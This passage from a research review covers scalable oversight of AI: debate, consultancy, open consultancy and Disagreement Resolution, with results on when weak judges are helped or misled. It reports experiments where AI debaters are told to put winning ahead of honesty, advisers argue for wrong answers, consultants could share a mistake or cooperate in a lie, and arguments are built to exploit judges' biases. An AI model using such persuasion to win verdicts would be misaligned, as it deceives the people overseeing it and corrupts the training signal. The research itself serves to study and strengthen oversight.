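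Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, answered by calculating that, for the larger Qwen pair, random judges with the same approval rates would differ by only about one macro-F1 point, compared with the 14 observed. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pair and about 11 for each of the two logic pairs. The gains are therefore real, but on code the accuracy gain is only about half as large as the macro-F1 gain.

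### The critic has to be better than the judge

Suppose a judge that is right 70% of the time on its own always adopts the critic's verdict instead. Its accuracy then equals the critic's, so it gains only if the critic is right more than 70% of the time. A critic that is right 80% of the time raises the judge's accuracy by ten points, and one that is right 65% of the time lowers it by five.

The error rates that Elasky and colleagues report make it possible to compare this example with their results:

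| Judge | Accuracy with the bare solution | Critic's accuracy | Judge's accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 78% |

In the three pairs where debate helped the judge, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate, and debate raised the judge's accuracy to about the critic's level. In the other two pairs, copying the critic would have raised the judge's accuracy little or not at all.

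A gap in problem-solving ability doesn't predict the outcome nearly as well. The gpt-oss debater and the larger Qwen debater each solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than their judges did, but only the Qwen judge gained. A debater that is better at checking solutions than at writing them isn't enough for the judge to gain either, because every pair had one.

Another test used the same debates from the larger Qwen pair but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. Given only the solution, the stronger judge had a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the weaker judge. After debate, it scored 0.84, nearly the same as the weaker judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. This is expected under the condition, since a better judge has less to learn from the same critic.

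Debate's advantage also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the original Qwen judge did better in consultancy, and the advantage fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more reliable estimate for the pair. The same prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, so no single prompt gives a neutral comparison.

### Does the judge have to check?

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and answer a questionnaire about each verdict to see whether judges had checked anything themselves. In the three successful pairs, judges had done some checking of their own for 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate. For Qwen3-4B, it was 67% in consultancy and 53% in debate. No person verified these labels. The drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large for sampling error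 to explain.

The goal of one programming task was to find a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the Qwen judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the smallest possible total, the judge made up a three-node test case and found the error.

The gpt-oss judge wrongly rejected a similar objection. A program printed 4 for the input 0 when the correct output was 1, and the critic identified that input. The judge incorrectly stated that the program had a special case for 0 and approved it with 99% confidence.

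These examples show why checking is useful, but a judge can also gain without checking, by copying a better critic. Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges were mostly "rubber stamping". The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that a judge gets right) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but a judge who checked reliably should have caught more of the critic's mistakes.

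Conversely, a judge who can check may gain from a critic who is no better than itself. Suppose that both are right on 70 of 100 solutions, but not the same 70:

| Who is right before the debate | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Both | 50 |
| Only the judge | 20 |
| Only the critic | 20 |
| Neither | 10 |

Copying the critic leaves the judge at 70. If the judge instead examines the 40 disputed solutions and settles three-quarters of them correctly, it gets those 30 right plus 50 of the undisputed ones, for a total of 80. A judge that checks disputed solutions can therefore gain from a critic no more accurate than itself, provided the critic makes different mistakes, whereas copying helps only if the critic is more accurate.

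Elasky and colleagues can't separate the two requirements because both were unmet in the same two pairs. They describe the condition as a hypothesis that fits five pairs. The debater and judge in each pair came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. An equally accurate critic from another family might be more useful.

### One critique gives most of the benefit

Judges did about as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening assessment as when they saw the full debate. In the three pairs that gained from debate, the two formats led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. With the Opus models, the shorter format also cost about half as much per puzzle, $0.76 instead of $1.55. On the code problems, adding a second independent consultant produced no significant gain for the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's judge less accurate.

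The critique helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge, approved wrong solutions on 18.3% of all puzzles in consultancy and 8.3% in debate. A proposer's explanation helps a judge recognise a correct solution, but it also makes a wrong one look better. When critics erred, they mostly missed flaws. They invented objections in 1% to 2% of cases on the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% on code, where a false account of what a program does is harder to spot.

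The researcher who questioned the metric also argued that this format isn't really debate, because the critic has no reason to oppose the proposer. He called it a "scaffolded grader" and said that supervision methods need testing with adversaries. Although a second opinion from a model aiming for the correct answer helped some judges, the experiment's findings are limited because a judge that adopts the critic's verdict would have no protection from an adversarial critic.

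### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

Elasky and colleagues first left mathematics out because benchmarks mark only the final answer. In pilot debates, a critic sometimes accepted an unproven step in a solution that happened to end with the right number. They added competition mathematics in June 2026, with three pairs, and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of pair and subject. The macro-F1 scores for mathematics show that the choice of baseline matters:

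| Judge in mathematics | Bare solution | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Of the three judges, only Qwen3.5-35B scored higher with debate than with the bare solution, by about five points. gpt-oss-20B was about as accurate with debate as with the bare solution, and the smallest judge was less accurate with debate. Consultancy made all three judges less accurate than they were with the bare solution.

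Faulty answer keys can also distort such comparisons. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, judges seemed to approve wrong programs 90% of the time after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark, where an automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks. One task specified a series of dates that included both endpoints, but its test required one date fewer, so a judge who correctly approved a ten-day series from 1 to 10 January was marked wrong.

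### Letting the models settle the disagreement

Jiang and colleagues tested a cooperative alternative to debate called Disagreement Resolution. Two models answer a question independently and discuss it only if their answers differ. At each turn, both look for the specific premise or step on which they disagree, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the transcript and answers. In the debates used for comparison, both models had to defend their original answers throughout.

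The questions came from GPQA, from SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in over 100 subjects. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which exactly one consultant was right. Picking a consultant at random would therefore give 50% accuracy. On GPQA, the results were:

| Consultants | Judge | Better consultant alone | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
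|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma-3-4B | 60.3% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o-mini | 65.4% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma-3-4B | 65.4% | 46.8% | 74.3% |

Across all three datasets, judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate. The debate result was no better than picking a consultant at random. Judges working alone averaged 19.6%, but they had to choose among all the options, so much of the improvement over working alone may come from narrowing the choice to two. Disagreement Resolution also beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons after Jiang and colleagues balanced the sample so that each consultant was right about half the time.

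The judge contributed almost nothing to these results. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. If $P_T$ is the share of discussions that end in agreement on the truth, $P_D$ the share that end in disagreement, and $q$ the judge's chance of picking the right side of a dispute, then accuracy is roughly

$$A_{\text{resolution}} \approx P_T + q\,P_D$$

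Under Disagreement Resolution, the judge's skill has little effect on accuracy because the consultants disagree in at most 4% of cases ($P_D$). In debate, the two sides always disagree, so accuracy is roughly $q$. Disagreement Resolution is therefore more accurate than debate when the consultants agree on the truth more often than the judge can identify it in a debate.

This explains the results by judge strength, which Jiang and colleagues measured with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants and GPT-4 as a third judge. Disagreement Resolution was more accurate than debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judge on each dataset, but less accurate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. The trend is uneven. On GPQA, Gemma-3-4B was slightly more accurate alone than GPT-4o-mini (26.2% versus 24.6%) but gained much more from Disagreement Resolution. However, a gap of 1.6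 points on 126 questions is a weak basis for ranking judges.

Consultants can also persuade each other of the wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 63.6% of its disagreements with GPT-4o, but judges averaged only about 38% accuracy on those questions after the two models had discussed them. Judges who read separate reports from the same models scored about 57%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest and say that debate would be similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. But in a debate one model still argues for the other answer, whereas a judge who accepts every consensus will be wrong whenever the two models share a mistake or cooperate in a lie.

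### Is judge accuracy the right target?

A method can produce accurate verdicts without providing any supervision. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are usually right on many tasks, so the judge would be accurate, but a model that started lying would succeed every time. Disagreement Resolution works almost the same way once the consultants agree.

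Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. Let $p_\top$ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one instead. The agent score difference is

$$ASD = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities, about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because it rewards lying as much as honesty. A model trained on the judge's verdicts has an incentive to be honest only if the score is positive.

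When identical debaters write at the same time, the judge reads the same exchange whichever side the model takes. Then $p_\bot = 1 - p_\top$, and the new score rises and falls with the judge's probability of answering correctly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this, so their criticism isn't a reason to reject accuracy as a measure of such debates.

They do say that the two measures differ for consultancy, but this depends on the scoring rule. The two hypothetical judges compared earlier, who both average 75% in consultancy, show this if their accuracies are treated as probabilities:

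| Judge | Belief in an honest adviser | Belief in a dishonest adviser | Logarithmic score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Sceptical | 75% | 25% | 1.10 |

The logarithmic score favours the sceptical judge. In their experiments, however, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a squared-error version to avoid infinite values. The formula they give for it simplifies to

$$ASD_{\text{Brier}} = 2\,(p_\top - p_\bot) = 4\bar{p} - 2$$

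where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability that the judge gives the right answer across both assignments. Both judges in the table would score 1.0. With randomly assigned sides, this version ranks protocols exactly as the judge's average probability does.

The experiment used 100 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The stronger models arguing to the judge could use a calculator in some cases. The judge scored 1.24 alone, 1.38 to 1.42 with simultaneous debate, and 0.28 to 0.37 with consultancy. By the formula, the average probability it gave the right answer was about 81% alone, 85% or 86% with debate, and 57% to 59% with consultancy. Debate's advantage over the judge alone is small for a sample of only 100 questions, while consultancy did much worse than either.

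The case against using judge accuracy as a measure is therefore strongest when models choose their own answers, because accuracy then depends partly on how often they choose correctly. Assigning sides at random removes that dependence, and OpenTrust would score only 50%. Accuracy is still the right measure of how often a system's verdicts will be correct in use. For training, the difference between the rewards for honesty and lying matters more, and neither Elasky and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues measured it.

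## What happens when the AI chooses which answer to defend?

A deployed model defends the answer it prefers, which is usually right, rather than one assigned to it. Gemini Pro 1.5, the main debater in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, preferred the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions without one and 71% of image questions. In assigned consultancy, it has to defend a wrong answer half of the time.

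When Kenton and colleagues looked only at the answers the model preferred, a lone adviser convinced judges equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges a little less accurate when the model's choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Whether judges are more accurate with a debate or a lone adviser therefore depends on how often the model chooses correctly.

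### The argument for open consultancy

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should compare debate with an adviser that picks its own side. During training, the adviser picks an answer and justifies it, and its reward is the probability that a less expert judge assigns to that answer. After training, the judge is no longer used and the adviser's pick is the final answer. This is close to ordinary RLHF, although a reward model in RLHF also scores qualities other than convincingness and may have memorised some of the true answers. Debate would need to beat this method to be worth its extra complexity.

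Roger expects the method to work even if the adviser would like to mislead people, because training rewards it only for being convincing. An adviser that knows how convincing the judge would find the best case for each answer gets the most reward by defending the answer with the more convincing case, so it picks the correct answer whenever the case for that answer is more convincing. Assigned consultancy beats guessing only under the same condition. If the two cases are equally convincing, a hostile adviser can get every such question wrong, while random assignment gets half of them right. Roger replies that anyone who knew the judge couldn't tell the cases apart should flip a coin instead of asking an AI.

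Open consultancy could even beat debate if judges are erratic. In one of Roger's toy models, convincingness varies randomly from case to case, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around an average of $\epsilon$ for correct answers and $-\epsilon$ for incorrect ones. The judge of a debate compares one case of each kind, so the correct answer wins with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

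where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, debate is right only 56% of the time. An adviser that can't foresee the noise does best by always defending the answer with the higher average, so it is always right. The model assumes that a case is just as convincing next to its rival as it is alone, which Roger admits is somewhat unrealistic. It also rules out the main benefit that debate is supposed to have.

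An adviser that can choose its answer can also reason before committing to one. If the truth of a mathematical claim depends on a long calculation, the adviser does the calculation first and then defends the result. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation openly, because half of the time the result will contradict that answer.

One of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments defended the 50/50 split in a reply to the post. The researcher said it was meant to measure how much information a supervision method adds, and was never proposed as a way to use an adviser. Without the split, a judge could score well just by trusting a model that is usually right. The researcher also said that a trained debater could choose its answer too, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger agreed that assigned consultancy is useful for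 checking whether debate works, but still preferred to compare debate with the strongest available alternative when deciding which method to use.

Another commenter doubted that the correct case is more convincing when a judge hears only one side. A model can write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. A judge in a debate sees both arguments and can accept only one. If the false case is more convincing, an adviser trained to convince will always defend it, whereas an adviser assigned a side at random will defend it only half the time. Roger conceded that debate will probably work better with very capable models, but considered it an open empirical question when the difference starts to matter.

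Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY, and a 50% probability that it would beat both on GPQA if the adviser reasoned before choosing. Both predictions are about advisers trained to be convincing. The two experiments described next used models without this training, so they can't confirm or refute either prediction.

### People questioning an unreliable assistant

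*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment close to open consultancy with human judges. People answered four-option multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. The chatbot was a 52-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to be helpful, and nobody told it which answer to defend. Some were exam questions from MMLU, and the others came from QuALITY, with a limit of five minutes per question, too short to read the whole story.

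| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best of 20 samples of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People did much better with the model than either did alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. The model alone missed 42.8% of MMLU questions and the pair missed 24.6%, so people reached the right answer on at least 43% of the questions that the model gets wrong when it answers directly. The figure for QuALITY is about the same. Part of this gain came from getting better answers out of the model, as the 20 samples of reasoning also did. Compared with the model using those samples, people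 corrected at least 28% of its errors on MMLU and 30% on QuALITY.

Participants found several ways to check the model. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotes and looked for them in the story. On MMLU, they asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation between options so that earlier replies couldn't influence later ones. They learned to trust its factual claims but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. These techniques expose careless mistakes, but a consistently deceptive model would be harder to catch.

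The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per dataset. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each but excluded one who scored 84% on MMLU without help and one who scored 89% on QuALITY. They wanted participants who needed the model, but excluding the strongest people also makes the model look more helpful. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors couldn't, but their accuracy barely improved with practice. Even at the highest confidence level, their combined vote was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions.

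### An adviser or debater with its preferred answer

The accuracies Bowman and colleagues report don't show how well people did on the questions where the model preferred a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues separated such questions from the rest, but their judges were models.

The researchers reused their existing transcripts. They recorded which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly, with access to the hidden text if the task had one. They had already run each consultancy twice, once for each answer, so for open consultancy they kept the run in which the adviser was assigned the answer Gemini had given. For open debate, they took the ordinary debates and labelled the debater defending Gemini's answer as the protagonist. The other debater still had to argue against that answer. The judge's overall accuracy in open debate is therefore the same as in ordinary debate, and the labels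 only add a new way to break down the results.

With this shortcut, the adviser model never chose which answer to defend. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and to put winning ahead of absolute honesty. If it had chosen the answer itself, it might have argued differently, for example by admitting doubt.

When a single AI advised them, judges were highly accurate if the model's preferred answer was right and did badly if it was wrong, because they accepted it about equally often in both cases. When an opponent argued against the preferred answer, judges accepted it as often or less often. They lost a little accuracy when it was right but caught many more of the wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues give the breakdown for GPQA and QuALITY only in charts without printed numbers, and their written conclusions are about groups of tasks.

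Debate lost its lead in overall accuracy when the AI chose which answer to defend. Debate had beaten assigned consultancy on all nine tasks, but open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on the tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either open protocol, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy. Much of debate's earlier advantage therefore came from making the adviser in assigned consultancy defend wrong answers half the time.

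Assigned consultancy also makes a model's mistakes look easier to catch than they are. Judges were about as accurate in open consultancy as in assigned consultancy when the adviser defended the right answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it defended the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because a model chooses wrong answers mainly on hard questions, which are hard for the judge too. Random assignment also makes the adviser defend wrong answers to easy questions, where the judge is more likely to notice the mistake.

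The small loss of accuracy when the protagonist was right is unsurprising, since the opponent then had to attack a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose their answers, even if they choose the same one, but they didn't test this. In the later experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic is also free to agree with the proposer.

### How often must the model be right?

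Invented numbers show how the trade-off works. Suppose that in open consultancy the judge is right 90% of the time when the model's choice is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. This judge accepts nine answers in ten regardless of whether they are true. Suppose that in open debate the two figures are 85% and 40%. If the model chooses correctly with probability $p$, the judge's accuracy is

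$$A_{\text{consultancy}} = 0.90\,p + 0.10\,(1-p), \qquad A_{\text{debate}} = 0.85\,p + 0.40\,(1-p)$$

Debate is 5 points less accurate than consultancy on questions where the model is right and 30 points more accurate where it is wrong. If the model is right on a share $p$ of questions, the two protocols are equally accurate when $5p = 30(1-p)$, which gives $p = 30/35$, or about 85.7%. Debate is more accurate when $p$ is below that value, and consultancy is more accurate when it is above.

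| How often the model chooses correctly | Open consultancy | Open debate | Accepting every choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 71% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 71% |
| 84% | 77.2% | 77.8% | 84% |
| 88% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 88% |
| 95% | 86.0% | 82.8% | 95% |

The middle three rows use the rates at which Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred the correct answer. With these numbers, one protocol leads at 84% and the other at 88%, each by less than a point, so a small change in the model's accuracy is enough to reverse the ranking.

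The last column is less favorable to both protocols. When the model is right more than half the time, a judge who accepts right and wrong answers equally often can't do better than accepting everything, because most of the answers the judge rejects are correct. Even the debate judge beats accepting everything only when the model is right less than about 73% of the time. But accepting everything, as in the hypothetical OpenTrust protocol, provides no supervision.

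Accuracy also weights both kinds of error equally. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, debate's gain counts as 150 instead of 30, and the break-even rate rises to 150/155, or about 97%. So in medicine or security, an opponent could be worth having even when the model is rarely wrong. This calculation assumes that the judge's success rates stay fixed as the model improves, but a better model's remaining mistakes will probably be harder to catch, with or without an opponent.

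Reserving debate for questions on which two models disagree is one way to use it where it helps most. At most one model can be right on each of these questions, so on average their answers are correct no more than half the time, well below the break-even rate in the example. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of this approach with models that answer questions about images. On the disputed questions, judges were generally more accurate than the individual models, and more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But when one model was much better than the other, both protocols could make the answers worse. This fits the calculation, because the better model is then right in most disputes, and a judge who overrules it is usually wrong.

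### Verdicts as a training signal

In the example, the judge is equally accurate under both protocols when the model is right 85.7% of the time, but training would reward the model differently under each. The lone adviser wins 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, while the protagonist in a debate wins 85% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training on a weak judge's verdicts in open consultancy risks reinforcing the model's existing mistakes, and that open debate reduces this risk.

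A lower risk doesn't mean that training would correct the mistakes. The 85% and the 60% come from different questions, but a model learns to change its answer only if it would earn more by defending the other answer to the same question. In a debate between two copies of one model, a protagonist that switched sides would take over its opponent's role. If the judge picks the right answer in only 40% of the debates where the protagonist is wrong, the wrong answer wins the other 60%, and on average training would reward the model for keeping it. Training would favour the right answer only if the judge were right more than half of the time on the questions that the model gets wrong.

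Equal win rates for right and wrong choices in open consultancy don't show which way training would push the adviser either. On a question it got wrong, the adviser might have been even more convincing with the right answer, and training would then push it towards the truth, as Roger expects. Kenton and colleagues had the adviser argue for both the right and the wrong answer to every question, so their transcripts could test this, but they compare right choices on some questions with wrong choices on others.

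A judge trained with an adviser that is usually right may also learn to accept everything the adviser proposes. The adviser then earns the full reward whichever answer it picks, so the reward no longer provides a training signal. Roger's solution is to train the judge on assigned consultancies about questions with known answers, so that it learns to rate the justification and ignore the fact that the adviser chose that answer.

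## Why do judges accept persuasive wrong arguments?

A judge deciding whether an answer is right can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Accepting a wrong answer is usually the more common mistake, and it made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and format that Elasky and colleagues examined. Researchers have suggested that the judge may already believe the wrong answer, trust the AI that gave it, respond to style instead of evidence, or face an argument too long to check. Most of the experiments used questions from outside GPQA and QuALITY, so they show how judges can go wrong but not how often they do on those two datasets.

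### Beliefs that the judge already holds

People who judged debates about QuALITY stories had no prior opinions about the plots because they hadn't read the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on the pandemic and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each person judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a dataset whose labels experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o, which could cite sources, argued in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and judges assessed the claim before and after each one.

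| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical of the consensus | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both among people who accepted the consensus and among sceptics. Most of its advantage over consultancy came from the people who accepted the consensus, because hearing from a single adviser made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy wasn't significant (p = 0.2).

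The two groups began with similar accuracy, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor guide to whether they were wrong on a particular claim. The judge's first answer was more informative. When judges started with the right answer and a lone adviser argued against it, they kept it in only 49% of sessions. When they started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, they switched in 75%. The main problem in consultancies was therefore that judges gave up right answers too easily, not that they were especially stubborn. The human advisers in Michael and colleagues' experiment deceived judges at a similar rate, 40%, but those judges had no earlier belief to give up.

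Debate mainly protected answers that were already right. Judges who accepted the consensus and began with the right answer abandoned it in about 13% of debates, compared with 36% of consultancies. Debate corrected 62% of wrong first answers when the judge's confidence was 40% or lower, but only 33% when it was 70% or higher, which is the pattern belief bias would produce. Consultancy corrected 42% of mistakes in the high-confidence group, and the difference from debate wasn't significant, so Rahman and colleagues have no evidence that an opponent helps with firmly held false beliefs. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with models as judges.

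Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, linked the general belief more closely to the question. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also accept that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. About half of the judges began with the true general belief and half with the false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, with no hidden text.

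Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while judges' confidence increased. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the result wasn't significantly better than chance, so it doesn't establish that they had also revised the general belief.

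The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about ten points, so it could be the result of guessing. The group also started below 50%, so its score would rise somewhat if unsure people simply guessed again. Judges in two other conditions read debates before discussing them with others, and all three groups together rose from about 48% to 59%, a smaller but more reliable gain. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements, and no experts in the ten subjects checked them.

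Models were much more accurate than people before the debate, presumably because their training data covered the topics. This left less room for debate to improve their accuracy.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
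| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

Gemma, the weakest judge in the table, fell to about chance accuracy. It had answered many of these questions correctly on its own, but switched to the wrong answer after reading two well-written arguments. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so its decline wasn't specific to debate.

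Carro and colleagues then instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief. When the assigned belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt asked the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. The two models may have differed because they interpreted these conflicting instructions differently, so the result is weak evidence about how a model revises its own beliefs.

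### Trust in the AI's answer

Judges who have no opinion on a question may still trust or distrust the system that answered it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, along with a warning that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

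The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants scored 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many wrote in their explanations that they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support.

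An unsuccessful search is some evidence that an answer is right, but often not much. Suppose that a layperson finds no contradiction for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. After an unsuccessful search,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.95}{0.80}$$

If a judge starts out 75% confident, a search that finds no contradiction should raise the odds from 3 to about 3.6, and confidence to only 78%. A search that finds one should lower confidence to 43%. Over many wrong answers, the occasional large drops outweigh the small rises, so a judge who knew how informative the searches were would become less confident on average. Participants became more confident, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing. However, the model answered only 12 questions wrongly, and those may have been unusually hard to check.

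The research questions were also of mixed quality. Specialists reviewed those for the 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Unlike this experiment, an earlier one by Recchia and colleagues included a simple form of debate. Its 192 participants answered questions from the same four fields while chatting with GPT-3.5. Those who also saw a written argument for each option scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, so the arguments may have reduced how much people's own judgment lowered accuracy, but they didn't make people a useful check on the model.

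Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people using a chatbot did much better than either alone. On the MMLU exam questions, people who answered correctly sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

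The message counts are weak evidence, since harder questions naturally take more conversation, but the published accuracies fit the explanation closely. A person who scores 57.2% alone on four-option questions, and who either knows an answer or guesses, knows about 43% of the answers. If the person defers to a model that is right 57.2% of the time on the rest, the pair scores

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

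On MMLU, people with the model actually scored 75.4%. The calculation generously assumes that the model does equally well on questions the person can't answer. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, while people with the model reached 76.8%. Some real checking may account for the difference, since people could look up the chatbot's quotes in the story, but checking isn't needed to explain the MMLU result.

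### Arguments designed to exploit biases

Even a judge without a prior opinion might favour one side because of how it argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four short detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Each side made three speeches, one to set the scene, one to accuse and one to rebut.

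Liu and colleagues then rewrote the accusation and rebuttal of one side and left the other side unchanged. They used four techniques:

- Anchoring, which organises later arguments around facts from the opening speech.
- Verbosity, which adds words and supporting detail.
- Fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation.
- Jargon, in the form of legal or forensic language.

Each technique appeared in some debates on the side that named the culprit and in others on the opposing side. If a technique had appeared only in false arguments, its effect could not have been separated from the effect of the false claim. Each of 369 people judged one debate without seeing the story.

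The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None of these was statistically significant by itself, and the experiment was too small to show whether one technique works better than another.

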